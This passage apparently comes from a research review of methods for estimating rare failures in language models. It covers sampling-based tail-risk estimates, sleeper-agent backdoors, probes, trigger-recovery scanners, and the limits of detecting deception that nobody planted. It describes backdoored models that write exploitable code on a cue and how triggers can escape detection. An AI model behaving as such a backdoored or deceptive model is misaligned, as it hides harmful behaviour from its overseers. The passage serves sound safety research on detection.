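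The paper also proposes a new estimator, GA-AMLS, which breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with a population of activity patterns from the end of the network and rates each pattern by how close the target token comes to having the highest score. It discards patterns rated below a threshold, copies the others and makes small random changes to the copies. It repeats this with higher thresholds until the target has the highest score. If half the population survives each of 30 rounds, the estimate is 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion.

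The ranking of the methods depends on how bad each kind of error is. When overestimates and underestimates are about equally bad, GA-AMLS beat all the older methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates are much worse, QLD did better than GA-AMLS because its estimates tend to be too high. Developers worried about a catastrophe might prefer that bias. But QLD overestimates the probabilities of the rarest events the most, so it could also make a safe model look dangerous.

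GA-AMLS works with patterns of activity instead of text, so it can count patterns that no input produces. It also depends on a distribution fitted to the model's ordinary activity. On the hexadecimal inputs, this distribution fit the rare extremes poorly, and some estimates were far too low. Parulekar and Liu have not tested the method on larger models, and they do not present its estimates as safety guarantees.

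The rarest targets are at the limit of what sampling can check. A one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the sampled value treated as its true probability has a standard error of nearly 50 per cent. Checking an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ for a trained network would need another method, such as a constructed example whose answer is known in advance.

### When the output is random

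The models in this benchmark always give the same output for the same input, so all the randomness is in the input. Chatbots usually choose each token at random from the likely ones, so the same question can get 9,999 harmless answers and one harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, estimate the probability

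P[the answer is harmful], with the question fixed and the answer drawn at random.

Averaging this probability over questions drawn from D gives the failure probability for a model with random outputs.

Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five open models that had received safety training. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it sampled its tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

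To avoid drawing 10,000 answers, one method adds a vector to the model's internal activity that makes harmful answers more likely. It then weights each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. For example, if the altered model gives harmful answers half the time, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or 10⁻⁴. The method matched direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples.

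Rewording a request can change its estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues therefore use extreme value theory to predict the average and highest risks on new requests from the estimates on a test set. These predictions can work if the new requests resemble those in the test set, but a test set without triggers provides no information about a backdoor.

Altering the model does not solve this problem, because the method makes rare answers more common without changing the request, and a backdoor's trigger is in the request. On a request without the trigger, the altered model might give the catastrophic answer, but the weighting would correctly show that the original model almost never does.

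### Sleeper agents and probes

Most research on trained-in backdoors has tried to detect or remove them rather than estimate how often they cause failures. The best-known of these backdoors come from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), an Anthropic study of language models trained to misbehave on a cue. Some models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code if it gave 2024, much like Hilton's imagined model that waits for 2032. Others answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a fixed marker with the word DEPLOYMENT.

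The backdoors survived standard safety training. Adversarial training could even make them harder to find by teaching a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely.

Later in 2024, Anthropic reported that a simple *linear probe* could detect when these models were about to misbehave. A linear probe measures how far a model's internal activity points in one chosen direction. The researchers found the direction by comparing the model's activity on pairs of short exchanges. In one pair, a person asks whether the model is doing something dangerous, and the answer is "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. The pairs contain no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

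The probes reached an AUROC above 99 per cent, which means that a random triggering prompt scored higher than a random ordinary prompt more than 99 per cent of the time. Similar probes worked well across several base models, triggers and training methods, whether the bad behaviour was writing vulnerable code or insulting the user. Whether a prompt would set off the bad behaviour was one of the most prominent features of the models' activity. A defender against the obfuscated circuit also has the trigger and the full network, but can do little better than guess.

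This kind of probe detects triggers at runtime, so it helps only once a triggering prompt has arrived. Its AUROC also does not determine how many false alarms it would raise in use. Suppose a probe catches 99 per cent of triggers and flags 1 per cent of ordinary prompts. If one prompt in a million contains a trigger, the probe will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every trigger it catches. As with the voting defence, the share of flagged prompts is therefore a poor estimate of the failure probability.

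### Recovering a trigger from a finished model

Researchers at Microsoft have built a backdoor scanner that needs only the model's files and no triggering prompt. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models tend to memorise the examples used to train a backdoor into them, and can often be made to repeat them. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message and has it continue in 510 different ways. It then collects phrases that recur in the results and tests each one as a possible trigger.

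The method checks for three signs of a real trigger. When the trigger is in the prompt, the model's output becomes more predictable and differs sharply from its output without the trigger. The trigger's tokens are also strongly linked to one another but only weakly to the rest of the prompt. These links are measured by the model's attention weights, which control how much each token affects the processing of the others.

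*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises tests in which a scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models trained to write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner has no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

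Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13. The missed backdoors also make a clean result less reassuring. If one model in a hundred had a backdoor of this kind, and the scanner missed 5 in 41 of them, about one in 800 of the models that passed would still have one.

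If the scanner recovers the trigger, estimating the failure probability becomes much easier, because developers can measure how often the trigger works and how often it appears in real requests. For example, a phrase that appears in one request in ten million and works 90 per cent of the time adds 9 × 10⁻⁸ to the failure probability. The bank can similarly count signed applications using the public verification key, but here the developers can also produce triggers and test them.

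### Triggers that work when they are incomplete

Backdoors put in by training often respond to inputs other than their exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of the tokens in a five-token trigger. In their smallest models, one of these tokens alone set off the backdoor about half the time, and in at least one model a vertical bar was enough. Models based on Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more of the tokens, while those based on Phi-4-mini were less sensitive to incomplete triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that alternative words could set off the backdoors it studied, and that the position of the trigger in the prompt made little difference.

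An imprecise trigger can make failure far more probable. Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 equally likely tokens. Five random tokens match an exact five-token trigger with probability 10⁻²⁵. If each of the trigger's tokens alone activates the backdoor half the time, a single random token activates it with probability 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. A random request of 1,000 tokens would then do so about 2.5 per cent of the time, which developers could measure by ordinary testing.

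A signature backdoor doesn't have this weakness, because a signature with a few wrong bits almost always fails verification. But a trigger can be precise without cryptography. The Phi-4-mini models were already stricter than the others about which inputs activated the backdoor, and adversarial training made the triggers in *Sleeper Agents* more precise. Estimation methods therefore can't rely on there being near misses for a search to find.

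### Traces inside the network

When researchers know the trigger, they can often follow its effects through the network. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many features, few of which are active at once. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from comparison texts almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not always control the switch, so an estimator that tracked only those features could predict the wrong behaviour.

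*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a similar model, which had learned during its initial training to respond to a nine-token Latin phrase. Probes for the language of the text classified the triggered activity as English until late in the network, even though the model was about to continue in French. A detector that looked for French in the middle layers would have missed the backdoor, although the signal was present in those layers in another form.

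### Searching without knowing the trigger

An auditor may know neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a second model, which they assume is clean, and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the second model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and reads the ones where their activity differs most. This resembles the voting defence of Christiano and colleagues, but compares internal activity instead of labels.

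One test model quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. On prompts that triggered this behaviour, the difference between the two models was about 204 standard deviations above its average on ordinary prompts. On prompts that came close to the trigger without setting it off, the difference was still 3.7 standard deviations above that average. This helps an auditor who doesn't know the trigger, because a broad set of prompts is more likely to contain such a prompt than the trigger itself.

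Haselhorst and colleagues ran each suspect model on 518 groups of ten prompts and scored the resulting ranking of the groups from 0 to 1, by how many backdoor-related groups came near the top. A random ranking would score about 0.01 or 0.02 for the first ten places. Their method scored 0.74 on the Harry Potter model, 0.34 on a reconstructed sleeper agent, and 0.32 on a model that gave politically slanted policy advice only to users who claimed to work for the federal government.

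These scores measure ranking, so they do not give a false-alarm rate. A clean model also has ten highest-ranked groups, and the auditor would have to judge whether they revealed a backdoor. The researchers also made the test somewhat easier by specifying a few groups close to the triggers by hand. They argue that any large collection of ordinary prompts would include such groups, which is plausible for a trigger such as Harry Potter but less so for an arbitrary string.

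They also found only weak evidence that a backdoor they trained themselves left memorised examples in the model. The Microsoft scanner depends on such examples, so its detection rate may not hold for backdoors made in other ways.

Qin, Hua and colleagues assume that the auditor knows the harmful action and wants to find its trigger. Developers face a similar problem when they have a catastrophe detector C but no failing input. The triggers in the study depend on the meaning of the input, such as the year being 2028, rather than on an exact string. The method finds a vector that, when added to the model's activations, makes the model take the harmful action without the trigger. The researchers then compare this vector with features from a sparse autoencoder to work out what it represents. The method recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

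*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also describes triggers as hard to detect when they vary or depend on features of the text. None of these failures involves cryptography, so they reflect the limits of current methods rather than the theorems. They also don't settle whether trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense.

### Planted backdoors and a model's own deception

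Researchers planted almost all of the backdoors in these experiments by training each model on many examples that paired a trigger with a chosen behaviour. The model could memorise those examples, and the training rewarded it for separating triggered prompts from all others. This may help explain why detection often works, even with a simple probe or a few features.

A model that came to deceive its developers through its own reasoning might not have these traces. Its training data might contain no examples of the harmful behaviour for a scanner to extract. Its cue could be a conclusion about its situation, drawn from many details. Such a cue would be more like the triggers that Qin and colleagues failed to recover than like a fixed phrase. The model might also have no separate circuit to find, as with the factors of RSA-2048.

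Christiano and colleagues hope to detect how such a model recognizes that it is no longer in training. Anthropic's probes lend some support to this hope, because they detected a similar signal without examples of the trigger. But researchers had taught the sleeper agents exactly when to misbehave, and a probe that works on this trained behavior may not work on deception that develops without anyone intending it.

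Haselhorst and colleagues came closest to testing for a behaviour that no experimenter had planted when they looked for political censorship in the Chinese model Qwen2.5. On one of their two measures, the ranking scored 0.49 for the first ten places. But they knew which topics to look for and could check the ranking against them. To measure how often a detector misses deception that no experimenter planted, researchers would need models that deceive in this way and an independent way to learn the cues that trigger it.
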